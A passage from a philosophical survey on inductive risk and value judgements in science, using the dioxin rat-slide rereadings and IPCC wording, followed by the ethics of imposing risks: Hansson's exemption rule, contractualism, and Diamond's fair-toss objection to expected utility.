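Jeffrey was replying to Rudner (1953), whose *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* argued that no scientist can avoid value judgements. ("Qua scientist" means "in the role of a scientist".) The usual arguments for this conclusion relied on the facts that scientists choose what to study and have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner was dissatisfied with these arguments because scientists choose the topic before the research begins, and a good scientist tries to overcome prejudice. He wanted to show that even a perfect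 scientist would have to make value judgements during the research.

His argument starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

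The drug and the buckles fit the formula well, because a larger b means that a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify rejecting the batch. But both examples come from quality control, where accepting the hypothesis and shipping the goods are nearly the same act. Jeffrey observed that people rely on a law of physics in countless decisions, and a mistake would have different consequences in each, so it makes no sense to ask how bad it would be to accept the law wrongly. He therefore rejected the claim that scientists should accept hypotheses. Levi kept that claim but denied that scientists need to weigh practical consequences before they believe something.

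Rudner had expected Jeffrey's answer. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.2. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough, which again requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. He admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it hardly resembles science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey granted that such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but he did not think they could save Rudner's.

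The philosopher Heather Douglas sides with Rudner. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), she argues that scientists who estimate their uncertainty still have to judge whether the chance of error in that estimate is low enough, which moves the value judgement back a level without removing it. Henschen answers that in practice there are only a few levels. In an experiment with rats, the probability that a chemical causes cancer depends on statistical assumptions, which depend in turn on how well pathologists have identified the tumours and how evenly the experimenters have divided up the rats. At that point the researchers form a rough probability and stop, without having to accept anything.

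Henschen is right about belief. People can bet in ways that reveal how probable they think it is that a valve will fail without having accepted any hypothesis about their own confidence. But publishing "0.2" when one could have published "between 0.1 and 0.4" is an action, and other people will rely on the figure, which can do harm if it is wrong. Rudner's reply is therefore much stronger when applied to reports than to beliefs.

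### Three readings of the same slides

The argument remained rather abstract until Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined research on dioxin, a highly toxic industrial pollutant. She studied the choices that scientists make during research, long before anyone asks them for a conclusion. Much of her evidence comes from one experiment, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats daily doses of dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied on the results for years when deciding how much dioxin to allow in the environment.

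Rats get liver tumours even without dioxin, so experimenters have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as an effect. In an invented example of Henschen's, 25 of 100 dosed rats have tumours, compared with 15 of 100 undosed rats. If dioxin did nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 4% of the time. Researchers who tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm will therefore report an effect, while those who tolerate only 1% will not. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms tend to lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and missed effects tend to lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A larger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but according to Douglas a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. Most researchers use the conventional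 5%, although Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

The pathologists also had to decide what counts as a tumour. They examined the Dow slides three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry. Douglas compares the numbers of rats in which they found liver tumours:

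| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings were of the same rat livers. At the middle dose of dioxin, the share of rats with tumours exceeded the share among undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and only 16 in the third. The seven pathologists who did the third reading disagreed about many of the slides, so they voted and counted agreement among four of them as a consensus. Maine relaxed its limits on dioxin after that reading.

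A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none of them. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would help, because pathologists' errors would then tend to affect all the groups alike. But higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so pathologists could tell from the slides which rats had received them, and most of the doubtful cases were in those rats.

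Lastly, the toxicologists had to interpret the results. All three readings show a clear effect at the two higher doses and none at the lowest. One interpretation is that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. In the 1990 reading, eight of the nine rats with tumours at the middle dose also had liver damage, so perhaps the damage causes the tumours, and doses too low to do damage cause no cancer. The other interpretation is that the experiment was too small to reveal an effect at the lowest dose. With 50 rats at each dose, nobody could detect that a dose gives cancer to one rat in a hundred, yet the same rate in people would mean 10,000 cases for every million exposed. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

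She concludes that scientists who can foresee what a mistake would do outside science must consider those consequences at all these points, and so must make value judgements. The case partly supports her. The table shows that competent people could reach very different figures from the same tissue. Somebody had to choose among those figures, and the choice favoured either industry or public health, whether or not anyone intended it to. But the table does not prove that anybody's values affected the counts, because pathologists had revised their categories for rat livers in the mid-1980s.

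Defenders of the division of labour can reply that scientists should report their disagreements to officials. Henschen, following Schurz, argues that errors at the early stages all add to the uncertainty of the final result, so scientists can include them when they state that uncertainty. If pathologists cannot agree on the doubtful slides, they can count them all as tumours, then count none of them, and report both totals. This works well for one choice but becomes harder with many. Ten choices with two options each yield 1,024 versions of the result, more than any official will read. Scientists also cannot quantify every error. Douglas gives the example of studies that take the cause of death from death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how unreliable.

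Henschen also describes a toxicologist of Levi's kind, who would start from the hypothesis that dioxin does not cause cancer, demand strong evidence before giving it up, and count most doubtful slides as free of tumours. Henschen says this caution is not meant to serve anyone, though it sounds convenient for the chemical industry. The same caution protects the public by making it hard to conclude that a new drug does more good than harm. And a scientist who fails to find an effect has not concluded that dioxin is safe, so officials remain free to regulate it.

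The comparison with drugs is good, but the treatment of the slides doesn't fit Levi's rule. A scientist who suspends judgement about a slide should record it as doubtful. Recording it as healthy is a judgement, and officials who see only the total cannot tell that anyone made it. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the general point against Brian MacGillivray, who argued that risk assessment can be free of values. They grant that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

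### From belief to advice

Even if scientists could reach a probability without making any value judgements, they would still have to report it. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, uses this step to revive Rudner's conclusion. Officials usually want advice in a standard form, which is coarser than the adviser's own beliefs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" if it is between 33% and 66%. If a climate scientist's estimate is somewhere between 60% and 70%, either phrase might mislead. The scientist has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate the danger or to understate it, which is Rudner's problem again, even though the scientist has accepted no hypothesis about the climate. Steele also uses the difference between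 private and public decisions to complete Rudner's reply about probabilities.

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks careful wording can solve this problem, and he takes the IPCC as his model. An adviser who cannot defend a single figure can give a range. If even a range is too precise to defend, the adviser can say only in which direction things will change, or what will happen if a certain assumption is true. The adviser can always weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, so nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. In the case of dioxin, toxicologists could tell officials what the safe dose would be if there is a threshold, and what the risk would be if there is none.

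Stephen John (2015) replies, in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, that the panel still has to "translate" claims and so does not avoid the problem. The climate scientist could safely write "more likely than not", but that covers everything from 51% to 99%, and a government that would act at 80% learns very little from it. Hedging makes an adviser less likely to be wrong but more likely to be useless, and how to balance these risks depends partly on what the readers need the advice for.

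The threshold formula shows when the wording matters. Suppose the evidence supports any probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.4. An official who thinks a missed hazard and a needless precaution equally bad has a threshold of 0.5, and should wait whichever figure in that range the scientists report. An official who thinks the missed hazard 99 times as bad has a threshold of 0.01, and should act whichever figure they report. But an official who thinks it nine times as bad has a threshold of 0.1, and will wait if the scientists report 0.05 and act if they report 0.2. Scientists who give this official a single figure have in effect made the decision. If they report the whole range, they leave the decision to the official, who has to find a way to choose without a precise probability.

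Betz's proposal is therefore a good one for most purposes, but it needs a fixed standard of reasonable doubt, which is hard to keep when the stakes are very large. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. For most purposes, a chance of one in 10,000 is no reason for doubt. But if starting the reaction would be a million times as bad as a needless delay, it is better to wait whenever the chance is above about one in a million, and one in 10,000 is far above that. An adviser who calls the experiment safe "beyond reasonable doubt" has therefore already made a judgement about the stakes.

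### Keeping values from replacing evidence

Critics of value-free science sometimes underestimate how it protects us from bias towards funders. Henschen cites a survey in which 5% of published reports on new drugs were unfavourable when the manufacturer had paid for the research, compared with 38% when an independent source had paid. In another survey, 90% of government-funded experiments on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, found harmful effects, but no industry-funded experiment did. If scientists may let their values influence their results, it is hard to say why a company scientist shouldn't let loyalty to the company do so. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that anyone who allows non-scientific values to affect the justification of hypotheses must also accept bias towards funders and some of the questionable research practices that lead to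 many published findings other scientists fail to reproduce.

Douglas answers that values may affect how much evidence we demand but may never count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. This rule excludes the crudest kind of bias, but it may not be strict enough. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, points out that somebody can obey it and still make the evidence irrelevant. If a missed hazard is a million times as bad as a needless precaution, the scientist should call a chemical dangerous unless the probability of harm is below about one in a million. No experiment with 50 rats at each dose could bring the probability that low, so the scientist would have to call the chemical dangerous whatever the rats showed. This might be a wise decision, but it would be worthless as a statement about the chemical because it would reflect only how much the scientist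 fears cancer. This seems a strong reason to report the probability separately from the decision, as Jeffrey wanted.

Dressel's main question is whether Rudner was right about the perfect scientist. He imagines one who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the progress of science before everything else. This scientist has to decide whether to use a certain model, and four things can happen. Using the model may lead to a truth or an error, and not using it may mean missing a truth or avoiding an error. Writing U for the expected utility of each outcome, Dressel shows that the scientist should use the model if the probability that it leads to true results is greater than

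[U(error avoided) − U(error)] / [U(error avoided) − U(error) + U(truth) − U(truth missed)].

This formula generalises the threshold a/(a + b). The top line is the loss from using a bad model, and the last two terms are the loss from not using a good one. The formula does not specify whose losses to include, so the perfect scientist can count only losses to science, such as a wasted decade of research. Dressel therefore concludes that value judgements about the outside world are avoidable in principle, and that Rudner was wrong. Someone might object that ignoring losses to the public is itself a value judgement. Dressel replies that this only restates the rule that scientists may leave such values out.

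Dressel thinks scientists should consider values when two options are equally good for science. If one of them is also better for people's health, tossing a coin would be perverse, since choosing that option does science no harm. Such ties are more common than they might seem, because scientists can seldom say that a probability is 0.38 rather than 0.37. When one option is clearly better for science, scientists should normally choose it. If they reject it for ethical reasons, they should say openly that their choice is ethical, not scientific.

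In the most recent defence, *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) go further, claiming that the argument from inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar fact that scientists can be wrong. In their view, the 5% standard helps researchers decide whether to accept a result as evidence. Researchers accept a theory only after testing it by different methods and eliminating the alternatives, not because of one such result. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc think bringing in social values would make matters worse, because disagreements about values, unlike those about evidence, do not tend to fade as research continues.

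That is a fair description of how scientists came to accept that smoking causes cancer. It is less reassuring for a regulator, who may have one important experiment and a deadline. Pathologists were still arguing about the Dow slides twelve years after the first reading, and people were exposed to dioxin the whole time. Risk assessment is policy advice, and scientists often do it in a hurry. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc themselves note that a narrower version of the argument, which concerns only results with foreseeable practical uses, is a problem mainly for policy advice and perhaps for science done in a hurry.

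### How much of the division survives

Everyone in this debate agrees that wanting something to be true is not evidence for it. It seems possible, as Jeffrey thought, for a scientist to hold a probability without having weighed the consequences for anyone, so Rudner did not show that value judgements are inescapable for scientists as such. But officials would be wrong to assume that only facts went into a finished risk assessment. The dioxin figures depended on choices that the evidence did not settle, and most of these choices could not be seen in the result.

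The best version of the value-free claim is therefore a rule about how scientists should work, which is weaker than the claim that science contains no value judgements. Scientists should report probabilities or ranges instead of declaring things safe, and should show how the results change if they make the main disputed choices differently. When the evidence doesn't settle a choice, they should say which errors their decision makes more likely. They can also ask officials or the public which errors matter more, instead of relying on their own preferences. Asking about every choice would be impossible, but an agency can issue general guidelines.

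If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 for Design B is as uncertain as those of Rasmussen's team, the true chance of an accident could be anywhere from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000. A company that wants to minimise expected deaths should prefer B if the chance is below 1 in 50,000. A company whose managers think fifty deaths are 200 times as bad as one should prefer B only if the chance is below 1 in 200,000. Both thresholds lie inside the range. Engineers who report only the central figure of 1 in 100,000 are therefore choosing B for the first company and A for the second, though they may never have thought about the value of a life. If they report the range, they leave the choice to the companies, and both can see that the estimate is too uncertain to tell them yet which plant to build.

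## The view that the moral standing of a risk cannot be calculated

Hansson thinks that someone can know the probability and moral value of every outcome and still not know whether it is permissible to take the risk. He therefore rejects the usual division of labour between moral philosophy and decision theory, under which a company could calculate the right design once its engineers had determined the chance of an accident and its managers had decided exactly how bad each accident would be.

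### Diluting a harm

Moral philosophers have mostly worked out their theories for cases in which everyone knows the result of each act. It is wrong to kill a neighbour, but is it wrong to do something with a one-in-a-million chance of killing one? Hansson calls this the *causal dilution problem*. The problem is to work out what a moral theory that can judge acts with known results implies about acts that only might have those results.

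The more common utilitarian answer is to maximise expected utility, rather than to judge an act by how it actually turns out. If the actual outcome decided whether an act was right, an engineer who sent a heavy transport over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse would have acted rightly whenever the bridge held. Few people would agree, and the engineer, who has to decide beforehand, could not use this standard. But maximising expected utility assumes that the probabilities and the values of the certain outcomes are all we need, an assumption that is easy to miss because the approach is so familiar.

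Hansson sees no good reason to believe that we can derive our judgements about gambles from our judgements about outcomes that are certain. Doing so would make sense if judgements about certain outcomes were always more reliable, but in many areas of life we have more experience with uncertainty than with certainty. Parents deciding whether a child may cycle to school, for example, judge the risk directly and have had plenty of practice. Hansson would rather adjust both sets of judgements until they fit together better. He thinks that people who agree about all the certain outcomes could still reasonably disagree about the gambles.

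This argument puts the burden of proof on the defender of calculation, but it doesn't show that calculation gives wrong answers. We may also be bad at judging small probabilities, as Rasmussen's team suspected. When a judgement about a gamble conflicts with the arithmetic, perhaps we should give up the judgement. So Hansson needs particular cases in which the arithmetic still looks wrong after we understand the numbers.

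### A repairman, a hundred people and a factory

In his strongest example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person on hand can repair the leak, and if the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If they instead release the gas outside, he is in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 chance of dying from the fumes.

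The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which we must expose either one person to a 0.9 chance of death or a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each. If the people's fates are independent, the two cases look like this:

| Choice | Expected deaths | Greatest risk to any one person | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the repairman | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Release the gas | 10 | 0.001 | less than 0.01% |
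| Expose one person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Expose a hundred people | 1 | 0.01 | 37% |

Anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths has to send the repairman. Averages are also a good guide here, because there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that releasing the gas would kill fewer than two people. Hansson still thinks a rational manager may refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

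The case supports that modest conclusion, but it doesn't show that the managers should release the gas, which will probably kill about ten people who also have rights and have nothing to do with the factory. It also doesn't show that sending the repairman is wrong because he has a 0.9 chance of dying. Ordering him to go seems most objectionable, since much of the objection to letting him go disappears if he understands the danger and volunteers, even though the probabilities are the same.

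The case also depends on how the neighbours' risks are related. Suppose their deaths all depend on the wind, so that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 die and otherwise nobody does. Each neighbour's risk is still 0.001 and the expected deaths are still 10, but the managers could now release the gas and be 99.9% sure of killing no one. Someone who would send the repairman in the original case might well hesitate here. Expected utility theory can allow for this hesitation, because it applies to whole outcomes and can assign any value to 10,000 deaths at once. But the case is a reason not to judge a risk by the expected number of deaths or by each person's share of the risk.

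The choice between one person and a hundred is a better test of fairness because nobody has a special job. The calculation favours exposing the one person, but only by a tenth of an expected death, and many people would accept that small loss to avoid leaving one person almost certain to die. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, defends a principle that supports them. If two people differ in no other morally relevant way, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one who is more likely to die. Suppose each of the hundred had a 0.009 chance of dying, so that the expected deaths were 0.9 either way. The principle would then favour exposing the hundred, because we could get there from the one person's 0.9 chance by repeatedly moving a little of the danger from someone who has more of it to someone who has less. With a 0.01 chance each, however, the answer also depends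 on how many extra expected deaths we should accept for the sake of fairness, which the principle does not settle.

In Hansson's factory case, a polluting factory in Sweden brings the country economic gains that outweigh the total risk to health, but the people who live nearby bear all the risk and get only a small share of the gains. Suppose the factory is worth €10 to each of 10 million Swedes, and its pollution is as bad as a loss of €10,000 for each of 2,000 neighbours. The gains come to €100 million and the losses to €20 million, so an analyst who only adds them up will approve the factory, even though it leaves each neighbour €9,990 worse off.

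That is a good objection to adding up gains and losses without asking whose they are. But it would be just as good if the pollution were certain to give every neighbour a cough, so it isn't specific to risk. It also doesn't show that the factory should close. The country could pay each neighbour €10,000 and still gain €80 million, and if the neighbours freely accepted the money, it is hard to see who could complain.

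Hansson needs an example of two acts with the same probabilities of the same harms, one of which is morally worse. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one by comparing throwing a brick at somebody from a high building with throwing it off without checking whether anyone is below. If the first thrower has a poor aim and the street is busy, each brick might have a 1 in 10 chance of hitting someone. Both throwers act wrongly, but most of us would judge the first more harshly, because that thrower is trying to hurt someone. If that judgement is right, a list of possible injuries and their probabilities isn't enough to judge an act.

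### Rights, duties and consent

A theory of rights does not easily supply what the calculation leaves out. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in 1974, when he asked how low the probability of a harm can be before imposing the risk no longer violates someone's rights. If my right that you not kill me includes a right that you do nothing that might kill me, then you may not drive in my town. Hansson says that such a strict right would make human society impossible.

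Hansson can find nothing in the idea of a right that would set a probability, such as one in a million, below which the right lapses. Nozick pointed out that people who believe in rights of this sort also believe that stealing a penny violates them. If they don't allow small thefts, it is unclear why they should allow small probabilities of harm, although a slight chance of a grave harm differs from a slight harm. Duties have the same problem. A duty not to kill can't become a duty never to raise anyone's chance of death, and to decide how much we may raise it, we have to consider probabilities and benefits, which aren't part of the duty.

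A limit also requires us to know a person's probability of harm, which depends on how we describe the person. An actor from Indiana has one chance of dying in a car crash if we count him as an American man, and another if we count him as an actor or a smoker. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek says he thinks we should describe a risk in a way we could justify to the people who bear it. On his view, a mine owner should use the figure for coal miners, which is higher than the figure for everyone who lives in coal country. Kenneth Simons agrees in his 2018 review of the book for the legal website Jotwell, but asks whether the owner should also use the still higher figure for miners who are inattentive or who leave off their safety equipment.

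Oberdiek also tries to explain why it can be wrong to endanger someone who is never hurt. He compares a risk to a trap on a path. Even if I never take the path, the trap has removed a safe option and so made me less free. Simons doubts that this loss of freedom is the main reason endangering people is wrong. A surgeon might leave a sponge in a patient that could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does. The sponge doesn't make any of the patient's choices more dangerous than the others, but the surgeon has plainly wronged the patient. I think Simons is right that people mind such risks mostly because they might die. We can't determine from either explanation how much risk is too much.

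Letting people decide for themselves whether to accept a risk works well for the repairman, who can refuse to go, and perhaps for the night operator whom Design A might kill, if other jobs are available. It works badly for *risk impositions* (acts by which one party exposes another to a chance of harm) that affect a whole town. Requiring everyone to agree would create what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates", in which any resident can stop all the others from driving, and the others can stop that resident from heating a house with coal.

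Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions. But Rawls and Harsanyi both asked this, and their imaginary people chose different rules. If the people disagree about how to decide under uncertainty, nobody has shown that they would agree about risks. If we assume that they all maximise expected utility, they will agree, but only because they all made the same calculation. Hansson adds that real-life uncertainties are quite unlike not knowing who one is. For example, a woman who lives beside a chemical plant knows that she is one of the people exposed to its risks.

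### A right that others may override

Since neither a strict right nor a simple sum is acceptable, Hansson starts from a right with exceptions. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others, but good enough reasons can override it. He calls the search for these reasons the *exemption problem* and approaches it through a series of rules, each fixing a fault in the one before.

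Hansson allows a risk to a person if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. If we allowed a risk whenever someone gained more from it than others lost, a factory could poison its neighbours for the country's benefit. If we required each person to gain more from the risk than he or she loses, we would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey. We can permit traffic by allowing exchanges, so that I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way. But people rarely exchange identical risks. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while people in another town use those products and breathe the fumes from a factory that makes things you buy. The exchange may still be good for all of you, and Hansson's rule would then allow both risks.

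Requiring only that the system work to everyone's advantage is still too lenient. It would allow an unjust society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in comfort and safety. Hansson's final rule therefore also requires the system to be equitable, which means that the people at risk must get a fair share of its benefits. His *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) also gives an account of when risks are acceptable.

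If Ms Smith lives next to a plant, the rule requires the company to show a good enough reason for exposing her to its risks. Showing that the plant does more good than harm is not enough. Overriding her right doesn't cancel it, so the company may still owe her something, perhaps a warning or compensation.

This seems close to how many people think about traffic and factories, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fair share, and to compare the system with some alternative before saying that it works to Ms Smith's advantage. That takes numbers, since nobody can tell whether a system is good for her without knowing how likely it is to kill her. Hansson's rule therefore still needs risk assessment, but with a separate account for each person, followed by a judgement of justice about all the accounts together. The rule works best among people who can exchange risks. People who live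 above a nuclear waste repository in 10,000 years can do nothing for us in return, and it is hard to say whether the wealth they inherit is a fair exchange for the waste.

### Prospects or results?

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, they compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives. They don't add up different people's complaints, so a million people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

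When results are uncertain, contractualists need to decide which complaints to compare. A new airport might save each of a million people several hours a year, but give each of them a one in a million chance of being killed by a falling plane. Beforehand, the airport is in everyone's interest. But if a plane falls and kills someone, that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about losing a few hours would have been without the airport. Contractualists who judge by results (the *ex post* view) therefore seem to forbid the airport, along with most bridges and many other things.

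Those who judge by each person's prospects (the *ex ante* view) can allow the managers to release the gas. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) develops a version of this view that does not add people's claims together. The strength of each person's claim depends on the policy's expected value for that person. The repairman's claim against a 0.9 chance of death is then far stronger than any neighbour's claim against a 0.001 chance, so the managers should release the gas. Hansson also wanted to defend releasing it, but he thought it was only permissible, not required.

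The trouble is that a person's prospects depend on what we know. Suppose that a mining company employs 1,000 miners and can afford either a rescue team, which would save one miner, or better ventilation, which would save five. If it decides before anything has happened, every miner has a better chance of survival with the ventilation. If it waits until one miner is underground behind a rockfall, he faces certain death without the rescue, while each of the others gains only about half a percentage point from the ventilation. The *ex ante* view now favours the rescue. The number of deaths at stake is the same, and all that has changed is that the company knows a name. (Societies do behave like this. Hansson remarks that they pay far more to save trapped miners or people waiting for a heart transplant than to prevent deaths among people whom nobody can identify.)

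In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger argues that the *ex ante* view has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by results instead. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes a third option, discounting complaints by objective risk and ignoring risk that only reflects our ignorance. Suppose that one child in a million already has an allergy that makes a vaccine deadly, but no one knows which child. As far as anyone can tell, each child's risk is one in a million, but the objective risk to the allergic child is close to certainty, so that child's complaint keeps nearly its full strength. This approach gives less importance to whether we can identify who will be harmed. But it may bring back the excessive caution of the *ex post* view, since many harms that seem like chance to us may have causes already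 in place.

Another objection concerns what happens after the accident. If the airport was in everyone's interest beforehand, the victim's family seems to have no complaint left. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the *ex ante* view often cannot explain why we owe such victims compensation. This is a serious problem for the view because the promise of compensation is often part of what makes imposing the risk acceptable.

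Stephen John (2014) connects the dispute with public health in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that saving as many people as possible can conflict with saving those in the greatest danger, since most cases of a disease may occur among the many people at low risk. John finds that the *ex ante* view gives plausible answers in many such cases, but may be impossible to reconcile with all our intuitions. He concludes that it identifies something important but is not a complete ethics of risk.

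People who care about equality face the same choice, whether or not they are contractualists. Mongin and Pivato give an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One policy always gives Ann 3 units of welfare and Bob 1. Another gives 4 to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on a coin toss. The coin toss is more equal beforehand, because each can expect 2 units, but less equal afterwards, because the gap is 4 units instead of 2. Adler and Sanchirico would have policymakers care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". In practice, that means spending more to protect against pandemics and terrorist attacks, which threaten everyone a little and then strike a few people very hard.

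### Putting fairness into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can agree with Hansson about the repairman and keep the theory, by arguing that the managers described the outcomes too crudely. "One man dies" leaves out that his employer ordered him to an almost certain death. If the order is as bad as *w* extra deaths, whether or not he survives, then the expected harm of sending him is equivalent to 0.9 + *w* deaths, and the expected harm of releasing the gas is 10 deaths. Managers who think *w* is more than 9.1 therefore maximise expected utility by releasing the gas. The defender can treat the brick in the same way, by counting an injury as worse if someone intended it, and can also count lack of consent as a harm.

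The hardest test of this reply is an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. The hospital can toss a coin or simply give the kidney to Ann.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

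Whether the hospital gives the kidney to Ann or tosses a coin between her and Bob, one patient gets it, and the outcome is equally good whoever that is. So the toss has the same expected utility as giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". If he was right, the moral evaluation of gambles doesn't follow expected utility, and a premise of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is false. This is also the kind of case Hansson needs, since the values and probabilities of the outcomes don't settle which gamble is better.

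Many people have shared Diamond's view. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall a seaman called Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. One of the judge's reasons was that lots prevent favouritism, and anyone who maximises expected utility can accept that reason. Diamond's objection is a problem for them only if a toss is better even when everyone knows that the hospital is honest.

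Harsanyi replied that a social planner should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also replied that Ann and Bob have already taken part in a "great lottery of life", which decided who would be in whose position, so a second lottery adds nothing. This argument seems to justify too much, since a hospital that gave every kidney to a man could also say that everyone had a chance of being born male.

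Critics of Diamond also ask why the hospital should stop at one toss. If Ann wins, she is certain to get the kidney, which is what seemed unfair in the first place. Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed because Bob has had his chance, so a hospital that takes this into account has no reason to toss again. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural chance event may sometimes already have served as the toss, in which case another toss might do no good.

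They also show that someone can agree with Diamond without being incoherent. Their planner combines people's expected utilities in a way that can favour giving everyone a chance, most simply by multiplying them instead of adding them. In this example, a patient's utility is 2 with the kidney and 1 without it. If Ann gets the kidney outright, the product is 2 × 1 = 2. With a fair toss, each patient's expected utility is 1.5, and the product is 2.25. With a toss that favours Ann nine times out of ten, it is 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09, so the fair toss is best. Ann and Bob still obey expected utility theory, but the planner violates independence by ranking a toss between two equally good results above either one.

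Defenders of expected utility respond by including fairness in the description of the outcomes. "Bob dies after losing a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Bob dies without ever having had a chance", and the second can happen only if the hospital gives Ann the kidney without a toss. Once we count the unfairness, the toss has the higher expected utility and no axiom is broken. This redescription is legitimate because how an outcome comes about can be part of the outcome. Getting money honestly and getting it by theft are different outcomes, for example, and nobody would call a person irrational for preferring the first.

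But if we may always divide outcomes more finely, no choice will ever count as irrational. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can say that cocoa instead of tea is a different outcome from cocoa instead of coffee, and then the preferences are no longer inconsistent. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That is sensible, but it means we can't use the axioms to decide whether a fair chance is worth caring about, because we have to decide that before we can apply them to Ann and Bob.

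The new outcomes also conflict with the theorems, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that any outcome can occur with any probability. "Ann gets the kidney by winning a fair toss" can't be certain, because then the toss wouldn't be fair. Hansson makes a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks that however widely we define the outcomes, we will miss what is wrong with taking the risk itself, because that isn't a property of any of the outcomes. If a drunk driver passes a school and hits nobody, all the children get home safely. We can add to the outcome that someone had endangered them, but that is a fact about the probabilities.

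This difficulty may be avoidable. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened instead. Bob's death can then be worse if he never had a chance of getting the kidney. So a consistent theory can include fairness, but its objects of preference have to differ from those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof.

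Redescribing the outcomes also weakens Harsanyi's case for Design B. His theorem implied that fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one only if each person's utility depends only on whether that person survives. Once utilities also reflect consent and fair treatment, a neighbour's death may be worse than the night operator's. The company could then maximise expected utility by building A, or still by building B if it thinks the difference is small. The theory can no longer be used to choose between the plants until someone has judged how much consent matters.

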